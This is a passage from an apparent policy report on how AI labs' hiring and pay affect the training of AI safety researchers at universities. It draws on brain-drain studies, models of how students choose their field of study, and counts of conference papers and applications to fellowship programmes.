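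A university that trains more safety researchers than it has posts for would have a similar problem. It might keep some of them for a while on short contracts, and a head count taken during that time would show a gain.

### Indian computer scientists

Programmers are a better comparison for AI researchers than nurses are, and a larger share of India's programmers had left. Khanna and Morales (2024) calculate in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* that around 2000 the American IT industry had one Indian-born migrant for every two IT workers in India. In this report's terms, that is a hiring share of about a third.

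Most of them needed a temporary H-1B visa. Congress had limited these to 65,000 a year, and by the mid-1990s employers wanted more. Khanna and Morales used later changes in the limit, along with American demand for migrants from countries other than India, to separate the effect of American jobs from the effect of changes within India. They expected a stronger response in colleges and regions that already had many people in the United States. They used LinkedIn profiles to follow careers, along with official enrolment data.

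When the chance of emigrating improved, more Indian students chose computing and more workers moved into it. If the number of migrants from a region and occupation rose by 1 per cent, employment in that occupation and region rose by 0.56 per cent, mostly among young workers. Employment in India excludes emigrants, so any increase is a net gain. Batista and colleagues quote a different result from this research, that IT employment in India rose by 5.8 per cent when migration raised the earnings of Indians in the United States by 10 per cent.

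Khanna and Morales also built a model of the two economies and simulated 1995 to 2010 with half as many Indian migrants. Compared with that simulation, the actual visa programme left Indian IT output 25 per cent higher in 2010 and American output 1 per cent higher. When they left out people's ability to change occupation in response, the model predicted that India would lose from the same emigration. As in the theory, whether there is a gain depends on that response. The size of the gain is less certain because it depends on the model's assumptions about trade and innovation, among other things.

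Universities could not expect all of this gain. India had a software industry that could employ the programmers who stayed, and it grew by exporting what they made as work and demand moved to India. A university has no comparable way to pay more alignment researchers when the supply grows, because its posts depend mainly on grants and teaching budgets.

### When jobs abroad reward schooling, and when they do not

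Smaller countries have seen these gains too. Satish Chand and Michael Clemens studied Fiji, where studying some subjects, but not others, earned people points toward an Australian visa. According to Abarcar and Theoharides, enrolment responded differently in the subjects that earned points than in the rest. Students seem to have been responding to the visa rules, not just to the prospect of leaving.

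Abarcar and Theoharides also count two studies of less skilled migration as evidence of brain gain. Slesh Shrestha studied how the prospect of joining the British Army as a Gurkha affected the education and work of Nepalis who did not emigrate. Catia Batista, Aitor Lacuesta and Pedro Vicente tested the theory in Cape Verde. In a 2025 policy brief, Batista proposes a trial there that would link vocational courses to jobs abroad, to see whether the chance of emigrating makes more people enrol and finish.

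These cases are weaker guides to university research than those of the nurses or programmers, because finishing school is very different from completing a doctorate. They are more useful as evidence of the basic mechanism, because the possibility of leaving changed the education of people who never left.

In Mexico, by contrast, David McKenzie and Hillel Rapoport found that emigration to the United States reduced schooling, because the jobs open to Mexican migrants did not reward it. A teenager who expects to work on an American building site gives up a year of American wages for each extra year of school, and that year adds little to later wages. Both researchers argue elsewhere that emigration can raise skills at home, so their Mexican result is hard to attribute to bias against that theory.

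Batista and colleagues cite the study for the general point that a country's loss of skill depends heavily on whether employers abroad want skilled workers. When they don't, the result can be Schiff's negative brain gain. Labs could cause this too if they hired many people without doctorates and paid them about as much as people with doctorates.

Money sent home by emigrants also helped pay for schooling in Mexico. When the recession that began in 2007 hit Mexicans working in the United States, spending on education fell for a time in the places they came from. Families who receive money from abroad can keep a child in school even if the child sees little reason to be there. A professor who joins a lab doesn't usually send part of the salary back to the department, so universities mostly lack this kind of compensation, apart from any research grants the companies choose to make.

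### Losses in eastern Europe

After several eastern European countries joined the European Union in 2004, their citizens gained the right to work in other member states at different times, depending on the country and the industry. Giesing and Laurentsyeva used these differences to study how firms were affected when graduates left. Batista and colleagues report that labour costs rose by 7 per cent and productivity fell by 6 per cent. Both effects faded as the firms adjusted.

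The Philippine and European results are compatible. Abarcar and Theoharides counted nurses over more than a decade, while Giesing and Laurentsyeva measured firms' performance, including before firms could replace the workers who had left. A country can have several bad years before it ends up with more skilled workers. In the Philippines those years were 2000 to 2003, when nurses were already leaving and the new students hadn't yet graduated. Abarcar and Theoharides found no significant change in child or maternal deaths, but they describe these results as noisy and not definitive.

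A research group would probably take longer to fill the gap, because a doctorate takes longer than a nursing degree and a new graduate cannot immediately replace a professor. McKenzie cautions, however, that large, sudden outflows are the easiest for economists to study and may do more damage than a steady flow that employers can anticipate. Lab hiring has been going on for years, so universities have had some chance to plan for it.

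Evidence about scientists and inventors in Europe is mixed. Joint research across borders declined in the EU's new member states when their best-connected researchers moved west. But when changes in the rules on movement increased emigration from European countries by 1 per cent, those countries' patent applications rose by 0.64 per cent in the following two years, apparently because migrants passed on knowledge from abroad. In Italy, where many young graduates left after a recession, a rise of one standard deviation in an area's emigration rate reduced the number of new firms there by 4.8 per cent. None of these studies counts how many people trained, but they show that a head count can miss changes in what the remaining people can do.

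### How far universities resemble these countries

The best evidence of brain gain comes from a few large, middle-income countries. Batista and colleagues say in their review that more research is needed on poorer and more fragile countries. Theoharides and Khanna, who co-wrote the studies of nurses and programmers, also co-wrote the review, which presents those studies as its leading examples. The results therefore rest on fewer independent judgements than the number of publications suggests, though this doesn't make them wrong.

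Research on skilled emigration lists several conditions that help the home country gain from it. Emigration must offer much higher pay for a particular skill, and the outcome must be uncertain. Colleges must be able to train more people, and the home economy must have work for those who stay or come back.

High pay abroad was a large part of what drew students in the Philippines into nursing. Abarcar and Theoharides put a nursing graduate's chance of reaching the United States at about 6 per cent, counting everyone with a nursing degree and not just new graduates. They found that a student who dislikes risk should still choose nursing over another degree at every level of caution they tried, but at the highest level the advantage was worth only about $30 a year. With a smaller pay gap, a cautious student would have needed a better chance of emigrating to choose nursing. If labs have to hire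 a large share of graduates before the prospect of a lab job attracts anyone new to the field, universities will lose many of the people they gain.

Visas also made it uncertain whether trained workers could emigrate, and lab hiring may not create the same uncertainty. The American government limited how many nurses and programmers could come, and a good nurse could wait years in the queue. No one limits how many safety researchers the labs may hire. If twice as many strong candidates complete their training, the labs can make twice as many offers, provided they have the money and want the staff. And because labs select by ability, weaker students may have little doubt about their chances.

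Most Filipino nurses who didn't get a visa stayed in the Philippines, as the basic model assumes, though some changed occupation. Researchers whom labs turn down can still leave universities for other jobs, because no border keeps them there.

The biggest difference may be in training capacity. Filipino nursing students paid about $1,200 a year in tuition, which gave colleges a financial reason to fill empty classrooms. A doctoral student in computer science normally costs a university money and takes up the time of a supervisor, whom the labs may also be trying to hire. Doctoral programmes are therefore much closer to the medical schools with fixed quotas that McKenzie describes. Fellowship programmes look more like the private nursing colleges, since they can start or grow within a year or two, but most of the people they train never become university researchers.

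The students' behaviour applies better to AI safety. In the Philippines and India, large numbers of people changed subject for a chance at a better-paid job that most would never get. A computing student who picks alignment over another branch of machine learning is making a smaller change than a Filipino who gave up a business degree for nursing, and has less to lose if they don't get the job.

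## How students respond to pay in technical fields

A computing student in California who is considering AI safety faces a much smaller pay gap than a Filipino nurse did, and she can earn good money elsewhere in the industry without a visa, so studies of how students choose between fields within one country are a closer guide to her decision. Most of these studies cover American undergraduates, and their findings need some adjustment to apply to doctoral students.

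### The cobweb model

Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, modelled how the time it takes to train engineers affects their supply and pay. More students choose engineering when engineers are well paid, but they graduate together about four years later. Their arrival pushes pay down and fewer students enrol, so about four years after that employers are short of engineers again. On a graph of pay against the number of engineers, the path spirals inwards like a cobweb.

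Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10,000 engineers earn $80,000 each. The government then starts a space programme, as the United States did when it set up NASA in 1958, and employers now want 13,000 engineers at the old salary. For each $1,000 rise in pay, employers want 200 fewer engineers, and 100 more people want to become engineers.

| | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the space programme | 10,000 | $80,000 |
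| Year 0 | 10,000 | $95,000 |
| Year 4 | 11,500 | $87,500 |
| Year 8 | 10,750 | $91,250 |
| Year 12 | 11,125 | $89,375 |
| Eventually | 11,000 | $90,000 |

At first employers have no new engineers to hire, so they bid pay up to $95,000. That salary attracts 1,500 more people, but when they graduate, employers will hire them all only at $87,500, which is $7,500 a year less than the salary that drew them in. Enrolment falls, some engineers leave the profession, and by year 8 pay has risen again. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), employers in such a market complain of a "shortage", and about four years later there is talk of a "glut".

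The swings shrink in this example because employers respond to pay twice as strongly as students do. If students responded more strongly than employers, each swing would be bigger than the last. Universities need a strong response from students to gain from lab hiring, but that response also makes the cycle worse.

Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineering differs from most labour markets in this respect because its courses are long and tightly prescribed, and because firms cannot easily find substitutes for engineering skills. In a thesis, Syverson extended Freeman's model from 1972 to 1986 and found that it still followed enrolment accurately. Spending on research and development (R&D) and engineers' starting pay relative to the income of other graduates were both important.

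Shorter training makes the cycle milder. The United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, and the National Academy of Engineering says employers can now adjust the number of engineers within a year by recruiting abroad. Fellowship programmes could similarly help the supply of AI safety researchers adjust faster.

### Whether students look ahead

Students in the cobweb model never learn to predict how enrolment will affect pay. But someone enrolling in year 0 could see how many others were enrolling and guess that pay would be lower when they all graduated. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, modelled students who make this kind of forecast and found that the model fitted American data reasonably well. They also found that enrolment was still "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

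The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of Ryoo and Rosen's work. In it, students chose a field based on the pay they expected over a career, and fewer entered when many were already enrolled. Ryoo and Rosen tested several assumptions about how students form these expectations, including that they look only at current pay, which produces a cobweb cycle. They concluded that students look ahead, so the number entering should swing less than in Freeman's model.

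Long, Goldhaber and Huntington-Klein (2015), in *Do completed college majors respond to changes in wages?*, compared the majors of American graduates with wages between 1982 and 2012. Graduates' majors were most closely related to wages three years earlier, when the students were in their first year. This timing fits both Freeman's model and the forward-looking one, because students who look ahead also use current wages to predict future ones.

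Even careful forecasters struggle to tell when a boom is ending. The National Academies point out that changes of direction are much harder to predict than long trends and show up in the data only years later. A new doctoral student can find out what labs pay now, but not what they will pay when she graduates.

The response also depends on whether the extra demand lasts. *Enrollment Responses To Labour Market Conditions* (Shimotsu and Majumdar, 2006) used Canadian data to estimate what happens when a country devotes more of its resources to R&D. After a permanent increase, the market for scientists and engineers adjusted fairly smoothly, over about two to eight years plus the four years of a degree. A one-off increase first produced more science graduates, then fewer than normal for a long time while the market absorbed the extra graduates. By analogy, a burst of lab hiring that ended after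 a few years could leave safety research with fewer new entrants than if the burst had never happened.

### How large the response is

Economists measure the response with a wage elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of students choosing a field when its pay rises by one per cent. *The Changing Importance of Earnings in College Major Choice* (Huntington-Klein and Ackert, 2018) estimates it for five samples of American graduates, with their degrees sorted into seven broad groups. The elasticity was about 0.44 in the oldest sample, born in the early 1950s, and 0.14, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.26 in the later ones. At 0.26, a 10 per cent rise in a field's pay would attract only 2.6 per cent more students.

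Huntington-Klein and Ackert conclude that students' response to wages, already weak, has become weaker. The decline is less certain than the weak response itself. People in the last two samples were born at almost the same time, in 1981 to 1985 and 1983 to 1987, yet their elasticities are 0.03 and 0.26. That difference is larger than the fall between the first sample and the last. The estimates also rely on ordinary year-to-year changes in wages, which may have coincided with other things that made a subject attractive.

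Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, came closer to showing cause and effect with an experiment on 488 undergraduates at New York University. They asked students what they expected to earn at 30 with a degree in each of several fields, and how likely they were to graduate in each. They then showed the students what Americans with those degrees actually earned and asked again. Many students had been badly wrong about actual earnings, and on average they overestimated the pay of women with business or economics degrees by 31 per cent.

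Before seeing the true figures, students who expected a field to pay 1 per cent more relative to the humanities had about 1.6 per cent higher odds of planning to study it over the humanities. But someone who loves engineering may also expect to be good at it and therefore well paid, so this comparison may confuse the effect of pay with that of liking the subject. When Wiswall and Zafar instead looked at how each student's plans shifted as her own expectations changed, the figure dropped to 0.15 per cent. If pay had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about one time in seven. Leaving out students who made very large revisions raised the figure to 0.275 per cent, which is harder to attribute to chance.

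First- and second-year students responded nearly twice as strongly as the whole group, probably because they could still change subject easily. Wiswall and Zafar also fitted a model of lifetime earnings, in which the response was smaller still. That response would have been several times larger if students had not minded risk. The main influence on their choices was taste, meaning whatever made a subject appealing apart from how much they expected to earn and how good they expected to be at it.

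The experiment recorded students' plans, not the degrees they earned, and a page of national averages influences them less than a friend's job offer does. Job openings may also matter more to students than salaries do. In *Skills, Majors, and Jobs*, Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2023) measured demand for graduates using about 153 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2017 and data on where each university's graduates live. If chemistry jobs multiply in Baltimore and Washington, for example, chemistry degrees should increase faster at universities whose graduates tend to live there than at other universities. The study found that a one per cent rise in demand for a subject's graduates led to about 1.3 per cent more degrees in it.

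| Study | What rises by one per cent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Huntington-Klein and Ackert | Average pay linked to a subject | 0.03 to 0.44 per cent more graduates choose it |
| Wiswall and Zafar, comparing different students | Own expected pay at 30 | 1.6 per cent higher odds of choosing it |
| Wiswall and Zafar, same students before and after | Own expected pay at 30 | 0.15 per cent higher odds |
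| Wiswall and Zafar, lifetime model | Own expected pay in every year | 0.04 to 0.06 per cent higher chance |
| Conzelmann and colleagues | Demand in job advertisements | 1.3 per cent more degrees |

A response of 1.3 would be very good for universities, because the number of people trained would grow faster than the number of jobs that attracted them. But Conzelmann and colleagues found that selective and research-intensive universities respond much less than others, and that the most expensive third of subjects did not expand at all. Most doctoral training takes place in research-intensive universities. Colleges that did expand relied on teachers outside the tenure track and, it seems, on bigger classes, but doctoral programmes have little room to do either.

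### The response universities would need

These elasticities measure the response to pay, but the break-even condition for universities depends on the response to the hiring share. The basic model's invented salaries, $100,000 at a university and $300,000 at a lab, connect the two. When labs hire one trainee in five, a trainee's expected pay is $140,000. A one per cent rise in the hiring share, from 0.2 to 0.202, raises expected pay by $400, or 0.29 per cent. For universities to break even, the number trained would have to grow by 0.25 per cent, which requires a wage elasticity of nearly 0.9.

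If labs hire half of those trained, the elasticity would have to be 2. Even for the first few hires, it would have to exceed 0.5, which is more than Huntington-Klein and Ackert found in any of their samples. The required elasticity falls as the pay gap grows. Filipino nurses could earn 13 times as much abroad as at home, so an elasticity of about 0.08 would have been enough when the first few left.

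Studies of majors probably understate how far students would move into AI safety, because changing topic within machine learning is easier than changing major. A small field can also grow quickly by drawing students from a larger one. If there were 10,000 doctoral students in machine learning and 100 in safety, the safety group would double if one in a hundred machine-learning students switched. The National Academies made the general point that shortages of doctorates should be short-lived if students can easily change their research area when new areas emerge.

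### People who joined the dot-com boom

In the late 1990s, investors poured money into internet and telecommunications companies, which offered high pay to attract staff. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) follows the careers of skilled workers in France. The share of new entrants to skilled work who started in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17 to 31 per cent, then fell to 19 per cent after the crash. Established workers hardly moved between industries, so almost all the adjustment came from people at the start of their careers.

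People who joined the industry during the boom started on about 5 per cent more than similar people who started elsewhere. That premium seems too small to have nearly doubled the industry's share of new recruits, so the number of openings probably also mattered. By 2015 the same people were earning 6 per cent less than their peers, and over the first fifteen years of their careers they had earned €18,000 less in total.

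Hombert and Matray concluded that people who joined the industry during the boom fell behind because the skills they learned then had gone out of date. People who joined just before the boom, and so could not have been lured by it, ended up equally far behind, which suggests that weaker candidates were not the explanation. People who joined between 2003 and 2005 soon caught up with their peers, so the industry was not simply a bad place to work after the crash. Only workers in technical occupations lost out, and most of the shortfall came from slow pay growth within jobs rather than from redundancies.

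Hombert and Matray (2026) reach the same conclusion about obsolete skills in *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*. They add that investors put a disproportionate share of their money into the firms whose workers' productivity later fell the most.

Students who forecast well would probably not have chosen these careers unless they enjoyed the jobs enough to accept the loss. More likely, they saw high starting pay and many openings, and could not have known how quickly their knowledge would become outdated. Someone who learns to study one generation of AI models at a lab may face the same risk. If students came to expect it, high starting salaries would attract fewer of them.

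The American computing market between 1994 and 2004 suggests a stronger response to pay than the studies of majors do. Bound, Braga and colleagues, in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, simulated what would have happened if firms had been unable to hire more foreigners than they did in 1994. By 2004, computer scientists' wages would have been 2.8 to 3.8 per cent higher, and 7.0 to 13.6 per cent more Americans would have worked in the occupation. These ranges imply that the number of Americans rises by at least 1.8 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in wages. However, some of those people would have moved from other technical jobs, which adds nothing to the number trained.

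Yan and Zhou (2025) examined the careers of almost a million American LinkedIn users in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*. From 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition, research jobs became more common in the industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. But they count anyone with "engineer" or "developer" in their job title as a researcher. Their comparison also follows the same individuals over time, so it shows people changing jobs and offers little evidence on whether more students trained.

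### Why doctorates are different

Higher industry pay raises both the reward for finishing a doctorate and the income a student gives up while studying. The student in the basic model needed more than a 20 per cent chance of a lab job to make a doctorate worthwhile. If labs raise researchers' pay by a fifth, to $360,000, and nothing else changes, she needs only about a 15 per cent chance.

Now suppose that pay rises by a fifth throughout the industry, while university pay stays the same. The software job pays $132,000 instead of $110,000. If she would live on a $40,000 stipend, each year of study now costs her $92,000 in lost earnings instead of $70,000. Spread over her career, the cost of the doctorate rises from $30,000 a year to about $39,000. She would need a 27 per cent chance of a lab job. A general AI boom could therefore put people off doctorates while labs were paying safety researchers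 more than ever. (Whether labs require a doctorate at all is a separate matter, taken up later.)

The National Academies doubted that a model built for engineers with bachelor's degrees would work well for people with doctorates. Doctoral students wait longer to enter the job market, so they have to guess their earnings many years ahead, and they may overrate their chances of making a discovery or getting a permanent post. Much of the demand for people with doctorates comes from universities, and research grants pay for doctoral students because projects need staff. More grants can therefore raise the number of students without raising demand for them once they graduate.

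This could mean that the number of safety researchers universities train depends more on funded places than on what labs pay, much as quotas limit the number of medical students.

In the late 1990s more than 80 per cent of new PhDs in the biological sciences took temporary postdoctoral research posts. The National Academies describe postdocs as a supply of trained people whom employers can hire immediately when demand rises. A lab that wants more staff next year can recruit from such a pool long before new students finish training, but the university then loses someone who was already working there.

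Some researchers are willing to earn less in return for the freedom to choose their own problems and publish the results. Economists call this a "taste for science." Suppose a lab pays $200,000 a year more than a university, and a student values that freedom at $150,000 a year and expects to have it only at the university. The lab job is then worth only $50,000 a year more to her, so the chance of getting it gives her a quarter of the incentive to train that it gives someone who cares only about pay. If she valued the freedom at more than $200,000 a year, she would turn the lab down.

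High lab salaries can draw more people into research training, but they can also draw researchers out of universities. A taste for science weakens both effects, because researchers who have it are likely to train whatever labs pay and to stay in universities afterwards. The extra people whom lab salaries attract are more likely to lack this taste, and so less likely to stay. Students who want to reduce the risks from AI may also train for little money, but they may still regard a lab as the best place to work.

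## Whether lab hiring has drawn students into safety research

The basic model assumed that labs pay $300,000 a year, which is near the bottom of what they offered safety researchers in 2026. A student who knew about those salaries had a good financial reason to consider the field. Many people have moved into safety research since 2022, but so much else has changed that it is hard to tell how many came because the labs were hiring.

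### What the labs offer

Anthropic advertises a salary of $350,000 to $850,000 a year for its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job. OpenAI advertises a salary plus company shares for its *Researcher, Alignment* and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* jobs.

| Job | Salary | Background the lab wants |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interpretability | $350,000 to $850,000 | Strong research record in any field, and some work on interpretability |
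| OpenAI, alignment | $295,000 to $500,000 | Doctorate or equivalent research experience |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000 to $500,000 | Strong research or engineering, with no safety experience needed |

University pay varies by country, department and rank, but the gap is large on any plausible figure. A new professor earning $150,000, which is 50% more than the model's hypothetical university salary, would make about half the minimum of OpenAI's pay range for alignment researchers. A doctoral student on the $40,000 stipend assumed earlier would need more than seven years to earn what a researcher at that minimum earns in one.

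Fellowships also pay well compared with the assumed doctoral stipend. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months, or about $65,000, which is more than a doctoral student would receive in a year and a half. MATS pays $5,000 a month and covers housing and meals. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship in April that also pays a monthly stipend.

Higher lab pay makes it easier for universities to gain researchers overall. If labs pay $380,000 and nothing else in the basic model changes, the student needs only a 14 per cent chance of a lab job to make her doctorate worthwhile, rather than 20 per cent. When labs hire one trainee in five, the wage elasticity at which universities break even falls from nearly 0.9 to about 0.7. This threshold is still higher than any of Huntington-Klein and Ackert's estimates for American graduates.

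In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said that safety staff at frontier labs earn as much as their colleagues. He put a junior engineer's pay at about $350,000 and guessed that more experienced people make over $1 million, though he had no private figures. Non-profits generally pay less. By his account, FAR.AI offered research scientists about $100,000 to $170,000, while METR, which tests what AI models can do, paid more than $300,000 for most jobs.

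If safety jobs pay the same as other research jobs at a lab, the salary gives students a reason to go into machine learning but not to choose safety over its other branches. Labs can still draw students towards safety if safety jobs are easier to get or require safety training. Anthropic wants its interpretability researchers to have worked on interpretability already, so choosing that topic improves a student's chances of being hired there. OpenAI's agent safety team will take people who have never worked on safety, so a student who wants to join it can write her thesis on something else.

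Labs rely heavily on engineers they already employ to build safety research into their products, according to interviews MATS held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. These jobs are therefore largely closed to new graduates and give students little reason to train in safety.

The number of openings is harder to establish than the pay, because one advertisement can lead to several hires and a company can leave it online after filling the job. OpenAI has advertised at least eight safety research jobs in San Francisco. Two are in the table, and the others are *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* (on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning), *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*. Kidd said that Anthropic's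 alignment science team was tripling in size every year, which suggests more openings than a list of job titles would.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

The longest record of growth comes from a 2026 project that classified every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine-learning conferences. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted the 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four categories: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 areas.

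| Year | Safety share (per cent) | Safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3 | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7 | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7 | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0 | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2 | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1 | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3 | 999 | 11,979 |

The share is a better guide than the number, because the conferences more than quadrupled in size. The share rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers. If the language model had missed another nine that year, the rise would be less than 13-fold. The increase since 2022, nearly ninefold in four years, is a more reliable estimate.

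Interpretability is the largest area, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286). Adversarial robustness research aims to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them, while red-teaming researchers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

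The line between safety and neighbouring fields is blurred. A paper on why a model gave a certain answer could count as interpretability or as explainable AI, an older field that belongs to the second category. The project's researchers adjusted their instructions to the language model until they thought its choices were fair, and they published its reasoning for each paper. Even if a third of the interpretability papers belonged elsewhere, the total would fall by less than 10 per cent, so mistakes of this kind cannot explain the growth.

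A larger problem is that the count leaves out rejected papers and the many pieces of safety research that appear only in workshops, preprints and blog posts. The figures are better evidence of how far safety has spread into mainstream machine learning than of the size of the safety field.

Counts of safety papers are even weaker evidence of how many people have trained. Most papers have several authors, and one student may publish three papers in a year and another none. A professor who moves a group of six students from image recognition to interpretability can produce several safety papers without admitting anyone new. Those students would still count towards the number trained, N, if they finished with research training in safety. But the university would have no more students than before, and fewer of them would be working on image recognition.

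### Who wrote the papers

The project also checked the author affiliations and acknowledgements in the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, about 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve did, or 16 per cent. The number of papers with a link had grown about 30-fold, and the number without one about 200-fold.

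By the project's estimate, the search missed around 10 per cent of affiliations with organisations on its list, and including them would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 or 18 per cent. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from outside the established safety organisations. Lab staff wrote or co-wrote some of the papers, with Google DeepMind appearing on 107 over the whole period, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

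Some of the remaining 800 or so papers from 2026 will have come from technology companies or institutes that weren't on the list, rather than from universities. The list also includes Mila, a Montreal research institute with close ties to universities, so some of the papers linked to the list are academic work too. Measuring growth in ordinary university groups would require sorting the authors by employer and identifying which were students.

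A paper with no link to a lab may still reflect the effect of lab hiring. A doctoral student can choose interpretability because she hopes to work at Anthropic, but publish with her supervisor and acknowledge only her university. Her paper would look the same as one by a student with no interest in working for a lab.

### Applications to fellowship programmes

Applications record people's intentions more directly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five rounds.

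| MATS round | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

More people apply in summer, so it is best to compare each summer with the one before. Summer applications rose by 23 per cent in 2025 and by 52 per cent in 2026. Before the last round had closed, Kidd said applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, which is a little higher than these figures.

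About 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, which leaves 1,633 newcomers. Even if everyone who applied in summer 2025 was a newcomer, the number of newcomers grew by 12 per cent in a year. Part of the increase may also come from publicity, since Kidd said that MATS had only just begun to advertise and had sponsored NeurIPS, the podcast interviewing him and several other venues.

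Many applicants had already spent years at a university. The share with doctoral-level education rose from 20 per cent in summer 2024 to 28 per cent in winter 2025–26, or from about 240 people to 360. MATS's commentary instead describes a modest fall, but its table shows a fall only in summer 2026. The education shares for that round add up to just 75 per cent, so it can't be used to judge the trend.

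Applications are a poor measure of how many people are trained, because MATS rejects nearly all applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications in summer 2026, or 5.7 per cent. The programme had 98 fellows in summer 2025, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, and 120 in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Applications grew more than twice as fast as places. About a fifth of the 2026 applicants also selected the policy track, which this report does not count as safety research.

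Anthropic's own programme has grown faster. The company planned a first group of 10 to 15 fellows for March 2025 and now says that more than 200 people have taken part. Kidd recalled that about 2 per cent of applicants got in. If that rate held throughout, the programme has had around 10,000 applications, more than the five MATS rounds combined, though this estimate relies on Kidd's memory alone. More than a third of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic, so the number of applications is probably the closest available measure of how many people want a lab safety job.

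Some universities advertise lab-funded safety research to their students. *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice from USC's Viterbi engineering school, recommends the fellowship to students about to graduate and states that they don't need a doctorate. A University of Chicago notice with the same title tells graduate students the exact stipend. Students at these universities can easily find out that labs pay for safety research, but the notices don't show that anyone changed their plans as a result.

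The most useful figure for universities would be the number of students who start a safety doctorate each year. This is hard to count because applicants usually apply to a computer science department, and many choose a topic only after they arrive. A count based on thesis titles would be more reliable, but it would only be available about five years later.

### What entrants say

MATS has asked its fellows questions related to why they entered safety research. In summer 2023, it asked what they might have done without the programme and let them choose more than one answer. Half chose independent research, 46 per cent chose studying on their own and 41 per cent chose a job at a tech company. Many, it seems, would have tried to do research anyway. But they had all just won a place on a selective research programme, and some may have wanted to do research because it could lead to a lab job.

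In 2025 MATS surveyed 123 former fellows about what they had gained from the programme. They most often cited greater research or technical skill (32 times), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). These answers don't show why the fellows chose safety research. The respondents also volunteered for the survey, and those who had done well were probably more likely to reply.

### Other reasons for the growth

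ChatGPT and freely available models explain the jump in papers better than lab hiring does. Hiring is a more plausible cause of the later rise in fellowship applications, though nobody has shown that it was.

If OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caused the growth in safety papers, that growth should have appeared within a year or two, in groups with and without connections to the labs. The share of safety papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, more than in any later year, and most of the growth came from outside the safety organisations. New students are an unlikely source of this growth. Papers are due at these conferences six or seven months ahead, so authors submitted the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024. A student who applied for a doctorate just after ChatGPT's release would have started in autumn 2023, and few first-year students publish that quickly.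 Most of the authors must already have been working in machine learning and changed topic.

Lab jobs could have influenced some of those changes, since a third-year doctoral student has more reason to think about employers than a first-year. But ChatGPT also made language models a popular subject for every kind of research. Someone could test how much of the growth this explains by calculating the share of language-model papers that dealt with safety each year. If that share stayed flat, safety research grew only as fast as language-model research overall.

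Open models, which anyone can download and examine, matter most for interpretability because a university group cannot look inside a model that a company keeps private. If open models drove the growth, interpretability should have grown especially fast, and it did become the largest area in 2023. Even Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and other outside tools, according to the University of Chicago's notice. But Anthropic also offers up to $850,000 for interpretability work, which makes it hard to separate the effect of open models from that of lab hiring.

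Other subjects fit the hiring explanation less well. Anthropic's fellowship also covers control and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Of the 2,328 conference papers, only nine were about control and five about model organisms. If students were simply following the labs' interests, there should be more such papers. But both subjects are new, and much of the work on them may have appeared outside the conferences.

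Philanthropies directly funded few of the conference papers. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest philanthropic funder in the acknowledgements, appears in 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers that the project could check, and the next largest appears in ten. But donations were essential to fellowships. MATS says that it could not run its upcoming programmes without them, so donors help decide how many fellows it trains, regardless of how many people the labs want to hire. Donors may also have influenced university students indirectly, through free courses and student groups, and the papers' acknowledgements would not show that influence.

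Concern about the risks of AI should draw people into safety research even when the pay is poor and the chances of a job are low. People who want only a lab salary should be discouraged as competition gets worse. Applications have kept rising although, on Kidd's figures, the field grows by only about 25 per cent a year. This is weak evidence at best that concern motivates applicants, because people who want only the salary may overrate their chances or learn about the competition late. The rise also fits a mixture of motives, since someone can worry about AI and also want a $400,000 salary for working on it.

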